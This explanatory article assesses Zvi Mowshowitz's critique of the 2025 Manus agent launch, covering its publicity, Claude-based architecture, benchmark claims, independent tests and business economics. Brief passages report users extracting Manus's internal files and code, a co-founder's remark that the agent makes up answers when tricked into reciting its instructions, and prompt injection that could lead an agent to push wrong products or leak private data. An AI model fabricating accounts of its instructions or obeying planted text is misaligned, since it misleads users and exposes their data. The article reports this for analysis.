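# Zvi Mowshowitz on the Manus agent hype of March 2025

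## The invite-only launch and Mowshowitz's first verdict

Manus is an AI agent that the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect opened to a small number of invited users in March 2025. For a few days many people on social media, and some in the press, took it as evidence that China was overtaking the United States in AI. Then users found that Manus ran on Claude, a family of models made by the US company Anthropic, and opinion reversed sharply. One of the sceptics was Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the widely read AI newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He thought that the company had marketed a modest product very well, and that many people who should have known better had believed the marketing.

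Mowshowitz is a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic, according to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's entry *Zvi Mowshowitz*. He writes his newsletter full-time. His weekly posts are numbered and cover dozens of items, many of which quote someone else and add his reply. There is also an audio version, and Pod Engine's *Don't Worry About the Vase Podcast* lists 536 episodes, the latest from October 2026. The format of the posts means that he works mostly from other people's reports and his own sense of whom to trust. He does not describe trying Manus himself in the passages about it in his issue of 13 March 2025.

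An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a code environment to carry out tasks of many steps with little human guidance. Where a chatbot asked about flights would write a paragraph about them, an agent is supposed to open the airline's site and rebook the ticket. The agent's reasoning and writing come from an underlying large language model, which takes in the state of the task and produces the next step. Some companies build agents on their own models. Others pay for access to someone else's model and build a product around it, which people call a wrapper, usually disparagingly. Manus was a wrapper in this sense, since Butterfly Effect had built it on Claude and on versions of Qwen, the openly released models of the Chinese company Alibaba.

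The other phrase that everyone used that week was "DeepSeek moment", meaning a Chinese release that shakes belief in the American lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that, according to TechTalks' *What is Manus, the AI agent taking on OpenAI Deep Research* (2025), matched the work of well-funded US companies without their resources. US technology stocks fell sharply. Mowshowitz already thought that people had overreacted to R1. In the issue that covered Manus, he called it impressive for its cost but overblown, and three months later, in *AI #120*, he noted that an updated R1 had come out to almost complete silence.

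### How the publicity worked

Accounts of the launch differ by a day. Wu Yangyu, writing on the Chinese portal NetEase, puts it on the evening of 5 March, while *Manus*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives 6 March. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, noted at the time that the company had released only a website and an introductory video, and that anyone who wanted to try the product needed an invitation code.

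The video drew much of the attention. In it Ji Yichao, the co-founder and chief scientist, who also goes by Peak, presents Manus in English as a completely autonomous agent and "potentially a glimpse into AGI", a line quoted in Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?* lists the office chores demonstrated, which were screening résumés, researching property and analysing stocks. Ji also shows scores on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, that put Manus ahead of OpenAI's agent. Fortune (2025) called the video slick and described the company as a lesser-known startup claiming to have surpassed the American developers.

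The launch did not look like a typical Chinese model release. DeepSeek, for example, tended to release its models quietly. ChinaTalk compared the Manus launch to the press push of a startup from Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley accelerator, and linked the style to the company's business. Butterfly Effect's earlier product, a browser assistant called Monica, was aimed at customers outside China, and its website did not mention being based there. The company made its video in English to reach that market.

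ChinaTalk reports that the company gave early access to selected YouTubers and Twitter personalities, whose posts kept the story going through the weekend of 8 and 9 March. Maginative, an AI news site, quotes two early users. Deedy Das, a venture capitalist, wrote on the Saturday that Manus had produced a professional analysis of Tesla stock in around an hour, work that he estimated would otherwise take about two weeks. Victor Mustar, head of product at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, called it the most impressive AI tool he had ever tried. Both had used Manus, so their impressions carry some weight. But a long report on a familiar company tends to look better at first glance than on a second reading, and Das did not mention in the quoted post whether he or anyone else had checked the analysis for mistakes.

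Shawn Wang, who writes and podcasts for AI engineers, said on ChinaTalk that a launch with codes only for influencers, followed by breathless threads, made him suspicious, though he added that people did like the product. If a company chooses its first users for their audiences, the early reviews come from people who gain by having something exciting to post, and readers without a code can't check them. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who took Manus more seriously than Mowshowitz did, had no code and had to borrow someone's account.

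The shortage of invite codes then became news. On 6 March sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, were asking nearly 100,000 yuan (about $13,800) for a code, according to China Daily. The Global Times, citing the state broadcaster's website, reported prices from 999 to 50,000 yuan and said that sellers were few and some refused to negotiate. ChinaTalk reported listings of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan but doubted whether anyone had paid that much. These were all asking prices, and none of these outlets documents a sale at the top of the range. The hundredfold spread in prices for the same code also suggests that there was no settled market. The listings show that some people expected to find a desperate buyer, but they are poor evidence of what access was worth to anyone and even weaker evidence of how good the product was.

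Critics accused the company of creating the shortage on purpose. Zhang Tao, a partner at Manus who led its product work, replied that Thursday in a WeChat post. He said the team had underestimated the interest and set aside only enough servers for a demonstration, so the invitations reflected a real limit on capacity. He also said that the company had never sold codes and, in the translation KrASIA printed, that it "has never allocated any budget for marketing".

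Zhang's claim about servers is believable. An agent that works on a task for an hour uses far more computing power than a chatbot that replies once, and ChinaTalk noted that response times were slowing as users arrived. ChinaTalk granted that limited computing power was certainly a factor, but it also suspected a second motive, because the company's plans depended on mass adoption and a loud launch with few places would help with that. The claim about marketing is harder to believe given the polished video and early access for influencers, though it could still be literally true if the company bought no advertising. Even a real server shortage can be good publicity, and Zhang's statement doesn't settle how much the company wanted one.

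The comparison with DeepSeek carried the story from social media into the news. Axios put it in a headline on 10 March, and a day later Semafor's *New AI agent unveiled in the latest win for China* (2025) said Manus was reinforcing fears of China eclipsing the United States. TechFinitive's *Manus proves Chinese can hype AI just as much as the US* attributed much of the excitement to DeepSeek rather than to Manus itself. That is plausible, because R1 had shaken the markets only about six weeks before and editors did not want to miss the next such story. A Chinese engineer who spoke to KrASIA compared Manus to a computer-use tool that Anthropic already offered, and complained that people now hyped anything in AI that fitted the story of China's rise. TechTalks called Manus a well-designed combination of existing models and tools whose implications were unclear.

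By then, users had prompted Manus to reveal its own system files, the output had pointed to Claude, and a co-founder had confirmed it. On Monday 10 March, people on social media were calling the whole thing a scam. So general readers saw the articles of 10 and 11 March about a Chinese triumph at about the time the people who had started the excitement were withdrawing their praise.

### What Mowshowitz made of it

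Mowshowitz published "The Manus Marketing Madness" that Monday. In the subtitle, as listed by the blog index Bored Reading, he wrote that there was at core "not much to see" but that Manus was a sign of things to come. In another line, quoted by a commenter on the forum Hacker News, he told readers to ignore the economist Tyler Cowen's assertion that Manus was ahead of its American counterparts, calling it "a rather silly way of summarizing the situation".

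Mowshowitz returned to the subject three days later in two short passages of his weekly issue, *AI #107*, subtitled "The Misplaced Hype Machine". He responded to a claim then circulating that Manus was the best general AI agent available, saying it was neither the best nor available. He said the product the company had shown to a small number of people was slow and glitchy, lost money on its users, and broke other companies' terms of service. He also said it had no guardrails, and in particular no defence against prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or file that an agent mistakes for instructions. In his view, the company had tuned it to a narrow set of tasks that influencers like to show.

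If Manus worked on a few standard tasks and broke down elsewhere, selected users would probably still post a stream of impressive clips, but the clips would be almost no evidence of how it would handle the next task from someone outside that group. Mowshowitz thought that other developers had reached this level of execution or a better one, and had decided to keep building until the product was reliable. He thought they also worried, correctly, that the big laboratories would soon make any stopgap they released obsolete. Butterfly Effect went ahead with a marketing campaign that he called well executed, and he wrote, "Good for them?"

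He was equally firm that the company's nationality had nothing to do with the product's faults. He thought it affected only the reception, and that people would have treated Manus as a curiosity if an American startup had released it. He made a similar complaint about attention in the issue's subtitle. OpenAI had released tools for developers building agents that same week, and he expected them to be a far bigger deal.

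At one point Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly that "Manus doesn't work." Two sentences later he allowed that it worked on a few standard cases, and he could support only this softer claim. Because invite codes were scarce, few people had used Manus enough by 13 March to know how often it failed. Mowshowitz was inferring a general failure rate from other people's anecdotes, and the enthusiasts were also relying on anecdotes when they concluded that Manus was generally competent.

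Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, described the mood best, in a post of 10 March that Mowshowitz reprinted. One day people were announcing the first AGI and China's victory in the race, and the next they were calling Manus an influencer scam and just a Claude wrapper. Wildeford's own view was between the two. He credited Manus with genuine innovations and thought it seemed useful, but not a massive advance. Mowshowitz read Wildeford's longer essay as agreeing with him that the dismissive description was much closer to the truth. He may be right about the essay, but the reprinted post is more favorable to Manus than Mowshowitz was.

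Mowshowitz explains how so many people got it wrong mostly in his reply to Robert Scoble, a technology blogger with a large following. Scoble had quoted a warning to be particularly sceptical of first claims about Chinese AI, and admitted he was guilty of passing on the excitement he saw among people in AI. In his defence, he said that he had shared disappointed users as well as delighted ones, and that he had neither the test suites nor the skills to evaluate Manus himself. He followed more than 20,000 people in AI and would go on sharing whatever many of them were covering. Mowshowitz replied that nobody can follow 20,000 people and think critically about what they say, and that anyone who tries will fall for the hype, drop information at random, or both. He himself followed fewer than 500 carefully chosen accounts, and did it full time.

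He didn't spell this out, but Scoble's rule of sharing what many people were talking about works tolerably well when those people have reached their views separately. In the week of the Manus launch, they hadn't. A limited group had access and many others were reacting to that group's clips, so a thousand excited posts might go back to a few dozen users and one video. A larger feed makes this worse, because the repetition looks like confirmation. A short list of trusted accounts offers some protection, but it depends heavily on the judgement of the person who drew it up.

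The explanation doesn't cover Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and AI enthusiast who had used Manus himself. Afterwards he announced that he had raised his probability of AGI by the end of 2025 from 90% to 95%, and now put it at 99.9% by the end of 2026. Cowen linked to the statement with approval. Mowshowitz commented that this is "very much not how any of this works", and added that Unutmaz's delight with Manus lowered his trust in Unutmaz's earlier delight with OpenAI's Deep Research.

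The update is larger than it sounds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. By Bayes' rule, moving from one to the other requires evidence about 2.1 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming that year as if it isn't. That is a fairly strong claim for a product launch. Manus ran on a model that anyone could already use, so its release gave no new information about how capable the best models had become. At most, it showed that a small team could get more out of them than people had assumed. That might justify some movement, but it is hard to see how it doubles the odds.

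### The paid creators of 2026

Whatever Butterfly Effect spent on publicity in March 2025, Manus was certainly paying for it a year later, after Meta had bought the company. In *Meta is running get-rich-quick ads for its AI tools*, an investigation for The Verge, Hart (2026) found a network of TikTok and Instagram accounts posting near-identical videos about Manus. The pitch was that anybody could find local businesses with bad websites or none, have Manus build a new one, and sell it to them over the phone. One official advertisement called this an easy side hustle that takes under ten minutes and could bring in $5,000 a month.

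Most of the accounts were a few months old and had never posted about anything else. The people running them seemed to be in their late teens or early twenties and often obscured their ties to the company. On LinkedIn, Hart found a contractor Manus had hired in January as a "viral growth expert" to lead and coach 10 to 20 creators. Most posts got no noticeable response, but a few drew tens of thousands of likes and shares.

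This evidence concerns 2026, when Manus had a new owner. It doesn't show that Manus paid anyone who praised it in the first week, and none of the reports from March 2025 alleges that. It does support Mowshowitz's sense that the company was more skilled at getting attention than careful about the basis for it. A Manus spokesperson, Ronghui Li, confirmed to Hart that the company worked with outside agencies on paid creator programmes, and said that creators were responsible for disclosing the payments on their own posts. Lawyers told Hart that such undisclosed deals probably break the law in several jurisdictions, and one of them considered the promises of income even riskier. Li said that Manus does not endorse exaggerated earnings claims, but did not answer when Hart asked what evidence the company had for those in its videos.

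## What Manus was built from and how well it worked

Mowshowitz called Manus a Claude wrapper with very little behind it, and he was right about what it was built from. Butterfly Effect mostly added scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan, and feeds the result of each step back to it. The value of good scaffolding depends on how well the finished product works, and by late 2025 there was better evidence on that than in the week of the launch.

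### One task from start to finish

In spring 2025, a writer for the United Nations University asked Manus to research Llama 4, a language model that Meta had just released. The request went to the executor agent, the only part of Manus that a user talks to. A separate planner agent worked out the steps, which appeared on screen as a to-do list.

The executor worked on a virtual computer, a simulated machine on a remote server with its own browser and a place to write and run code. At each step the underlying model read the state of the task and chose a tool, for example to open a page, run a script or save a file. The scaffolding ran the tool and returned the result to the model for the next step. For web pages Manus used Browser Use, an open-source program that converts pages into a form a language model can read and lets the model click and type. A user who examined the code counted 29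 tools.

Manus produced a report in about 15 minutes, and the writer described watching it work as "nothing short of remarkable". But the report gave more weight to criticism of Llama 4 than to its strengths, and Manus had not properly checked some of its sources, including Reddit posts that claimed inside information about manipulated benchmark results. Manus completed a long research task unaided but was weak at assessing evidence, an ability that probably depends more on the underlying model than on the scaffolding.

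A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task piles up web pages, notes and error messages. Co-founder Ji Yichao said that dividing the work among several agents helped to control the amount of text, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). The division also means that the executor can't see the other agents' instructions. If a user tricks the executor into reciting them, Ji said, it typically makes something up.

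### What Ji confirmed and what users worked out

A user asked Manus for the code running on its virtual computer, received it, and concluded that Manus was using Claude Sonnet with Browser Use and the 29 tools. Ji confirmed the basic architecture but played down the leak, saying that the team had only lightly disguised the code and that the code only received commands from the agents. He named the models as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1" and several versions of Qwen that the company had fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes). The team was also testing the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he thought promising.

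The claims about which models Manus used and how it was divided into agents rely on Ji's statements, while the count of tools and the identification of Browser Use come from the user's reading of the code. Ji said only in general terms that Manus relied heavily on open-source software and would not exist without it. It remained unclear which model did which job, and Dean Ball could not tell from using Manus.

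Ball and Ji also named different versions of Claude, though both were old. Anthropic had used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two models, one from June 2024 and an improved one from October, which many people called 3.6. In *Why Manus Matters*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that Manus used 3.6. Ji's "v1" most naturally means the June model, and Ji was in a better position to know. If he meant that one, the scaffolding contributed more to Manus's performance than Ball assumed, because Anthropic had released its own computer-use feature with the October model.

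Using Claude was awkward for a Chinese team because Anthropic did not offer it in China and, as Ball noted, ostensibly monitored for use there. ChinaTalk reported that the company operated from Wuhan and that running on Claude would make Manus illegal to operate in China. It suspected that this was why the company's website seemed to be inaccessible there. But the product formally belonged to an entity in Singapore, as the privacy researcher Luiza Jarovsky pointed out in a newsletter quoted by Axios.

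Mowshowitz was probably referring to this when he wrote in *AI #107* that Manus "brazenly violates terms of service", although he did not specify whose terms. If engineers in Wuhan were calling Claude while they built and tested the product, that is hard to reconcile with a ban on use in China. If the Singapore entity held the account and only people abroad reached the model, the company could at least argue that it complied. Neither ChinaTalk nor Ball describes how the account worked or reports any objection from Anthropic. The charge is probably correct, but nobody had established it. "Brazenly" seems fair because Ji named the model in public.

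The Qwen models did not raise the same problem, since Alibaba releases them openly and a Chinese company can run them in China. On 11 March Butterfly Effect announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team, aiming to run all of Manus's functions on Chinese models and computing platforms for users in China. That would have been a rather different product, so the scores and trials of March 2025 are weak evidence of how well it would have worked.

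### The GAIA scores

The company's main evidence of Manus's quality was its result on the GAIA benchmark. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but require some mix of browsing, reading images or files, and reasoning over several steps. People answered 92% of them correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, Level 1 questions typically need one tool or a short chain of reasoning, Level 2 questions need several tools, and Level 3 questions need long plans with many intermediate actions. Each question has a single correct answer, and answers are scored by exact match.

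Manus published the scores in the first column below and compared them with those of Deep Research, the OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. The other two columns come from OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025).

| GAIA level | Manus, one attempt | Deep Research, one attempt | Deep Research, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Level 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
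| Level 3 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 58.0% |

The company tested Manus in its standard mode, with the same configuration that users had. It copied OpenAI's one-attempt figures for Deep Research and left out the last column, where OpenAI had let the model try each question 64 times and kept the most common answer. Comparing one attempt with 64 would be unfair to Manus. But "one attempt" can involve very different amounts of work in a system made of several agents, and neither company said how much computing each answer used.

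The lead was one point on Level 2 and ten points on Level 3, but the public portion of GAIA has only 26 Level 3 questions. The company did not state which questions it had used, though its score of 57.7% matches 15 correct answers out of 26. If it used those, its lead over Deep Research was between two and three questions. The standard error on a score near 50% with 26 questions is about ten points, so luck could easily account for the gap. The Decoder also noticed that the company's bar chart started at 30% instead of zero, which exaggerated the lead.

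OpenAI found that GAIA's answers were widely available online and blocked several websites so that Deep Research would not find them. Manus's page mentions no such precaution. An agent that searches the web can find leaked answers by accident, so this isn't evidence of cheating.

GAIA was a reasonable benchmark to choose, and OpenAI had used it only a month earlier. But a seller can run several benchmarks and publish only the one where it leads, and readers can't tell whether that happened here. GAIA also tests only some of the abilities promised in the launch video. Every question asks for an answer, and an agent that is good at finding answers can still be bad at completing an airline's booking form.

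*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports later independent tests of 14 models on the 165 public questions, using two sets of scaffolding, neither of them Manus's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% with one set and a high reasoning setting, and 37.0% with the other set and no such setting. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% with both, so scaffolding alone may not explain the gap for Claude. Manus's own scores average about 73% when weighted by the number of questions at each level, so the company claimed a higher score with an older Claude model than the independent testers later got with a newer one. Manus's scaffolding may have been good enough to explain the difference, or its test conditions may have been more favorable.

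The claim spread without much checking. *From Mind to Machine*, an academic overview of Manus from May 2025, repeated that Manus had reportedly outperformed leading models such as GPT-4 on GAIA. The company's table had compared Manus with Deep Research, which ran on a version of o3, a much stronger model than GPT-4.

### What people found when they tried it

TechCrunch, a technology news site, tested Manus on everyday tasks and got poor results, BGR reported. Manus could not order food from a well-rated restaurant nearby or reserve a table. It failed to book a flight from New York to Japan despite precise instructions. When asked to build a game inspired by the Japanese comic *Naruto*, it returned an error after half an hour. The company behind Manus replied that the main purpose of the closed beta was to stress-test the system and find such problems.

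The reviewer for MIT Technology Review's *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus* had a much better experience, apart from crashes and an overloaded server. The reviewer asked Manus to list journalists who cover technology in China, find two-bedroom properties in New York for under $900,000, and nominate candidates for the magazine's list of innovators under 35. According to Fast Feed's summary of the article, Manus first offered five journalists and produced 30 when the reviewer pressed it. The reviewer compared it to an intelligent and efficient intern who sometimes misunderstands the job or cuts corners, but explains their reasoning and improves a lot with feedback. A Bloomberg reporter who spent a few hours with Manus, quoted in All About Industries' *Cannibalizing AI competitors?*, found it glitchy but "still incredibly impressive".

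Ball's trial is the most direct evidence on whether Manus was better than its American rivals. He gave it two tasks and judged that it did better on them than OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, which also operate a browser or a whole computer on the user's behalf. Operator had consistently struggled to book travel on the website of Amtrak, the US passenger railway. Manus managed it on the first try, although Ball stopped before paying because he did not trust the company behind Manus with his card details. He called Manus the best general-purpose computer-use agent he had tried, but said he had never tried one he would call good. He also saw it lose track of one task and get stuck in an infinite loop on another, and these may have been the same two tasks.

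Manus did better in these trials at gathering information than at carrying out transactions, as one would expect from an agent that makes occasional mistakes. A list of journalists with two bad entries is still useful, but one wrong click can ruin a booking. None of these testers saw it complete a purchase.

### Mowshowitz's charges

Mowshowitz reported no trial of his own and relied on what other people found. Manus was clearly "glitchy", since even the testers who liked it agreed. It was not unusually "slow" for research when it worked, since UNU's report took about 15 minutes and OpenAI's estimate for Deep Research was 5 to 30 minutes. It was worse under load, and a half-hour wait for an error message is hard to defend.

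The charge that the company had tuned Manus to a few uses that influencers like is harder for outsiders to test. TechCrunch's results fit it well, because ordering dinner is a very ordinary request for an agent. MIT Technology Review's results fit it less well. The property search resembled one of the company's own demonstrations, but the lists of journalists and innovators did not. Amtrak's website wasn't an obvious showpiece either. With so few trials, it is reasonable to think that Manus did best on the sort of task in its video, but not to conclude that it could do nothing else.

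The evidence on guardrails favours Mowshowitz. Ball, who liked the product, knew of no public comment by either founder on AI safety and no published account of any protections, including tests against prompt injection. Planted text could, for example, lead an agent to recommend the wrong product or send out the user's private data. OpenAI's *deep research system card* describes both kinds of attack and the company's countermeasures, which included new training data to make the model less susceptible and limits on the system meant to keep data from leaking even when an attack succeeds. Butterfly Effect may have had unpublished defences, but users had no particular reason to assume so, and ChinaTalk saw a hint of wider security weaknesses in how readily Manus disclosed its own files.

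Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed mainly about whether this was bad. Ball thought real-world use was how to discover which security problems matter, and he applauded the company for releasing the product. Mowshowitz replied that no sane person would use such a product for the tasks where it had an advantage. Ball in effect conceded much of this when he refused to enter his payment details, since buying things was one of the tasks where he thought Manus had the edge.

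Mowshowitz's summary judgement was that Manus "is neither the best agent, nor is it available". Nearly everyone did lack access, as fewer than 1% of people on the waiting list had received a code when MIT Technology Review tested it. Whether it was the best agent depended on the job. Ball would have picked Deep Research "any day" for research, but he preferred Manus for acting on websites, and Mowshowitz named no publicly available agent that did this better. Two tasks are weak evidence, but Mowshowitz had offered less for the opposite view.

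### The Remote Labor Index

A much larger independent test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), appeared that October. It used 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. The researchers gave six AI agents the original instructions and files. Three human evaluators then decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's.

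Manus came first with 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had 2.1%, GPT-5 had 1.7%, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.8%. Out of 240 projects, 2.5% is six and 2.1% is five, so Manus won by one project.

The researchers also had evaluators compare the agents' work in pairs, which captures partial progress even on projects that every agent failed. They converted the results into ratings, with the human professionals set at 1,000. Manus was first again, with 509 to Grok 4's 468, so evaluators would prefer its work to Grok 4's about 56% of the time. Manus had produced most of its entries in June 2025, before GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out, yet it finished ahead of both. Mazeika and colleagues ran those two models in general-purpose scaffolding, while Manus ran in its own, which is some evidence that the software around the model helped.

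The result comes from a version of Manus at least three months newer than the one Mowshowitz dismissed, so it can't show that he was wrong about the March version. But it is evidence against the idea that the company could only tune for demonstrations, because the projects were varied and the researchers kept nearly all of them private. Manus still failed on about 234 of the 240 projects. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing or malformed parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%.

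## Whether a product built on other companies' models could last

Mowshowitz could have been right that Manus was a bad business even if it worked better than he thought. Butterfly Effect was paying Anthropic for the main model Manus used, while Anthropic and OpenAI were building their own agents.

Mowshowitz based his argument on his belief that other developers had agents about as good as Manus. He thought they kept building quietly because they feared, rightly in his view, that the major labs would make a half-working product worthless. Butterfly Effect launched anyway, with what he called "atrocious unit economics".

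The claim about other developers is the hardest to check because it concerns products that nobody outside those companies had seen. Dean Ball thought it quite likely that American companies had similar agents behind closed doors or could easily build them, given that Manus ran on an old version of Claude. But he was also guessing, and neither he nor Mowshowitz named an example.

Both men used the word "steamroll" for what the labs would do, and Ball traced it to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that this had already happened to narrower products, such as tools for analysing PDFs, either because a lab added the feature to its own system or because the models improved until nobody needed the extra software. He thought it "very likely" that future agents from the labs would do the same to products like Manus, and he told ChinaTalk that this would worry him as an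 investor. Ball, otherwise the main defender of Manus against Mowshowitz, therefore agreed with him about its prospects.

Rohit Krishnan, an essayist who took part in the same ChinaTalk discussion, was less sure. He knew of coding-assistant companies that had gone bankrupt when the labs entered their market. But he thought nobody at the large labs cared enough about agents to build good ones. Claude could not search the web at the time, and one of OpenAI's best models could not take in documents. Engineers could always argue for waiting a year until a better model solved the problem, and he found that argument "really seductive". If he was right, the labs would be slow to compete, and a startup could earn a good deal before they did.

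### OpenAI's agent tools

OpenAI released its tools for developers on 11 March 2025. Mowshowitz called them "the actual starting gun" and expected them to matter far more than Manus.

The main one was the Responses API, which lets a developer's program give an OpenAI model a task and have it use several tools over several turns. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) lists three built-in tools, for searching the web, searching a company's own files and operating a computer. OpenAI also released the Agents SDK, free open-source code that could also run other companies' models, for dividing work among several agents, checking their inputs and outputs, and recording what they did. Together, the API and SDK did much of what Butterfly Effect had assembled for itself, so the next startup would have less to build.

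The computer-use tool was still unreliable. It completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, compared with 72.4% for people. OpenAI recommended human oversight and at first gave access only to selected developers.

Mowshowitz wondered whether the excitement over Manus had made OpenAI release the tools sooner, which would have made Manus a minor DeepSeek moment after all. The excitement might have moved the release date by a few days, but it can't have prompted the work, because OpenAI's announcement describes extra safety testing and customers who had already built products with the tools.

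His forecast about their importance held up fairly well. OpenAI later reported in *New tools and features in the Responses API* that hundreds of thousands of developers had used the interface to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which labs measure and bill text. That is a much broader effect than one product could have. But "starting gun" gives OpenAI too much credit, because Manus had started without these tools, and the same post announced support for MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

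### What one task cost

Unit economics means what a company earns and spends on each unit it sells, which for Manus is a task. An agent is expensive to run because the underlying model keeps no memory between steps. At each step, the scaffolding has to send the model the whole record of the task so far, including the instructions and every earlier action and result, and the model sends back a short command. The record keeps growing, and the company pays for its early parts again at every step.

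Ji (2025) published figures for this in July in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. A typical Manus task took around 50 tool calls, and the model read about 100 tokens for every one it wrote. Ji considered caching the most important thing to get right. When the input begins with the same text as the previous call, the provider can reuse its earlier calculations and charge less. With Claude Sonnet, a million input tokens cost $3 normally and $0.30 from the cache.

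Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. The first call sends 10,000 tokens and the fiftieth sends 59,000, so the 50 calls add up to 1,725,000 input tokens. At Ji's ratio, the model would generate about 17,000 output tokens.

Without caching, the input costs $5.18. With perfect caching, the company pays full price for each of the 59,000 tokens only the first time it is sent, and the input costs 68 cents. The output adds about 26 cents either way, at Anthropic's list price of $15 per million tokens. The task therefore costs between 94 cents and $5.43.

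The two assumed sizes are guesses, but the total is about right. By December 2025 Manus had processed 147 trillion tokens and created 80 million virtual computers, or about 1.8 million tokens for each computer. (A computer and a task may not match exactly.)

The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that Manus was paying Anthropic an average of $2 per task, according to two people with direct knowledge. In the illustration, a $2 bill would mean about three quarters of the input came from the cache. The reported figure does not include the cost of servers, and Manus was not yet charging anyone.

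Mowshowitz was right that the preview's economics were atrocious, mainly because it was free. It lost at least $2 on an average task, and running one task for each of the 2 million people on the waiting list would have cost $4 million. The company said it required invitations because it was short of servers, but The Information considered operating costs a bigger constraint, which gives the company a second reason. The cost per task was not outlandish, since Salesforce, the business software company, was charging its customers the same $2 for each customer-service task its agent completed.

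Long tasks were a harder problem. In the illustration, doubling the steps from 50 to 100 multiplies the input by almost three and a half, because later calls include a much longer record.

Much of Ji's post is about keeping that record cheap and usable. A timestamp accurate to the second at the top of the instructions ruins the cache because it changes with every call. Manus can drop the text of a web page from the record if it keeps the address, and it uses files on the virtual computer as a longer memory. It keeps rewriting its to-do list, partly to keep the goal near the end of the record, where the model is less likely to overlook it. It also leaves failed actions in the record so that the model is less likely to repeat them. The team had rebuilt the framework four times to learn these things, which is more work than "wrapper" suggests. Ji then published the lessons, so they can't have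 been much of a barrier to competitors.

Ji also had an answer to the steamrolling argument. The language models he had trained at an earlier startup became irrelevant overnight when GPT-3 appeared. This time he wanted Manus to benefit from progress in models, like a boat on a rising tide. That addresses one of Ball's two dangers, since a better Claude would also make Manus better, but a lab could still sell its own agent, which is the other danger.

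### Prices and revenue

Manus began charging before the end of March 2025. *Manus at $90M/year*, Asplund's analysis for the private-company research firm Sacra, describes plans ranging from a free tier with 300 credits a day to a $199 monthly plan with 19,900 credits. A task used between 200 and 900 credits, so a subscriber on the top plan paid $2 to $9 per task, at one cent a credit. That would cover an average model bill of $2, but heavier tasks also cost the company more, and free users brought in no revenue.

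Shawn Wang had argued on ChinaTalk that agents would be a good business because sellers could charge for the value of the work and compete with human wages. He imagined prices of $2,000 or even $20,000 a month. Manus instead used credits that tracked its computing costs, so its business was closer to reselling computing at a markup.

Customers still bought Manus. In August, Ji announced a revenue run rate of $90 million, according to TechNode's *Manus AI reports 90 million annualized revenue* (2025). A run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and TMCnet's *AI Agent Manus Posts $90 Million Annualized Run Rate* cautioned that this was a projection, not audited annual revenue. On 17 December, Manus announced more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the part that comes from subscriptions, and a total run rate above $125 million. It also reported growth of more than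 20% a month since its 1.5 release. However, the August and December figures imply average growth of between 3% and 9% a month, depending on which December figure is used, so growth must have been much slower before that release.

Growth apparently picked up after that. Zhou Hui (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Leida Caijing, cited reports from Caixin and The Information that recurring revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million by the end of June 2026. This figure is third-hand, and the company's own December statement is stronger evidence.

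None of these figures is profit. *Gross profit per token* (Tunguz, 2025) estimated that Meta paid 50 times Manus's gross profit to buy the company, assuming a price of $2.5 billion. That implies about $50 million a year after direct costs, or roughly 40% to 50% of revenue. Tunguz warned that he had estimated his inputs from press reports and similar sources. If he is even roughly right, Manus's unit economics had stopped being atrocious within a year.

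Mowshowitz said the March preview wasn't ready for anything beyond a demo. The December revenue can't settle whether he was right, because it came from later versions. People were paying for the product within weeks, which counts slightly against him, but some of them may have paid for a month out of curiosity and left. The company's announcement gave no figures on how many stayed.

The revenue is stronger evidence against his view of the business. He thought the company should keep quiet and keep building, but Butterfly Effect did far better by releasing early than that advice would suggest. Ball's worry as an investor also looks costly. Zhou puts the company's valuation at about $500 million in April 2025, and Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, covered a new funding round in October 2026 at a reported eight times that. But neither man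 said when a larger competitor would take the company's customers, and a company can earn a lot of money before that happens.

### The labs' own agents

The labs did build competing products. By the time of Asplund's analysis, OpenAI had combined Operator, Deep Research and code execution in its ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic had given its coding agent, Claude Code, web search and the ability to run several agents in parallel. Asplund saw a risk that Manus's main selling point would become a commodity. A lab that supplied Manus's models could also cut off its access. Asplund noted that Anthropic had restricted access for companies headquartered in China, by which time Manus had moved to Singapore.

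Manus survived this first wave. The ChatGPT agent scored below Manus on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, and Manus's revenue kept rising. Smaller competitors also appeared, as Mowshowitz had predicted. One of them, the American startup Genspark, had reached $36 million in annualized revenue by May 2025.

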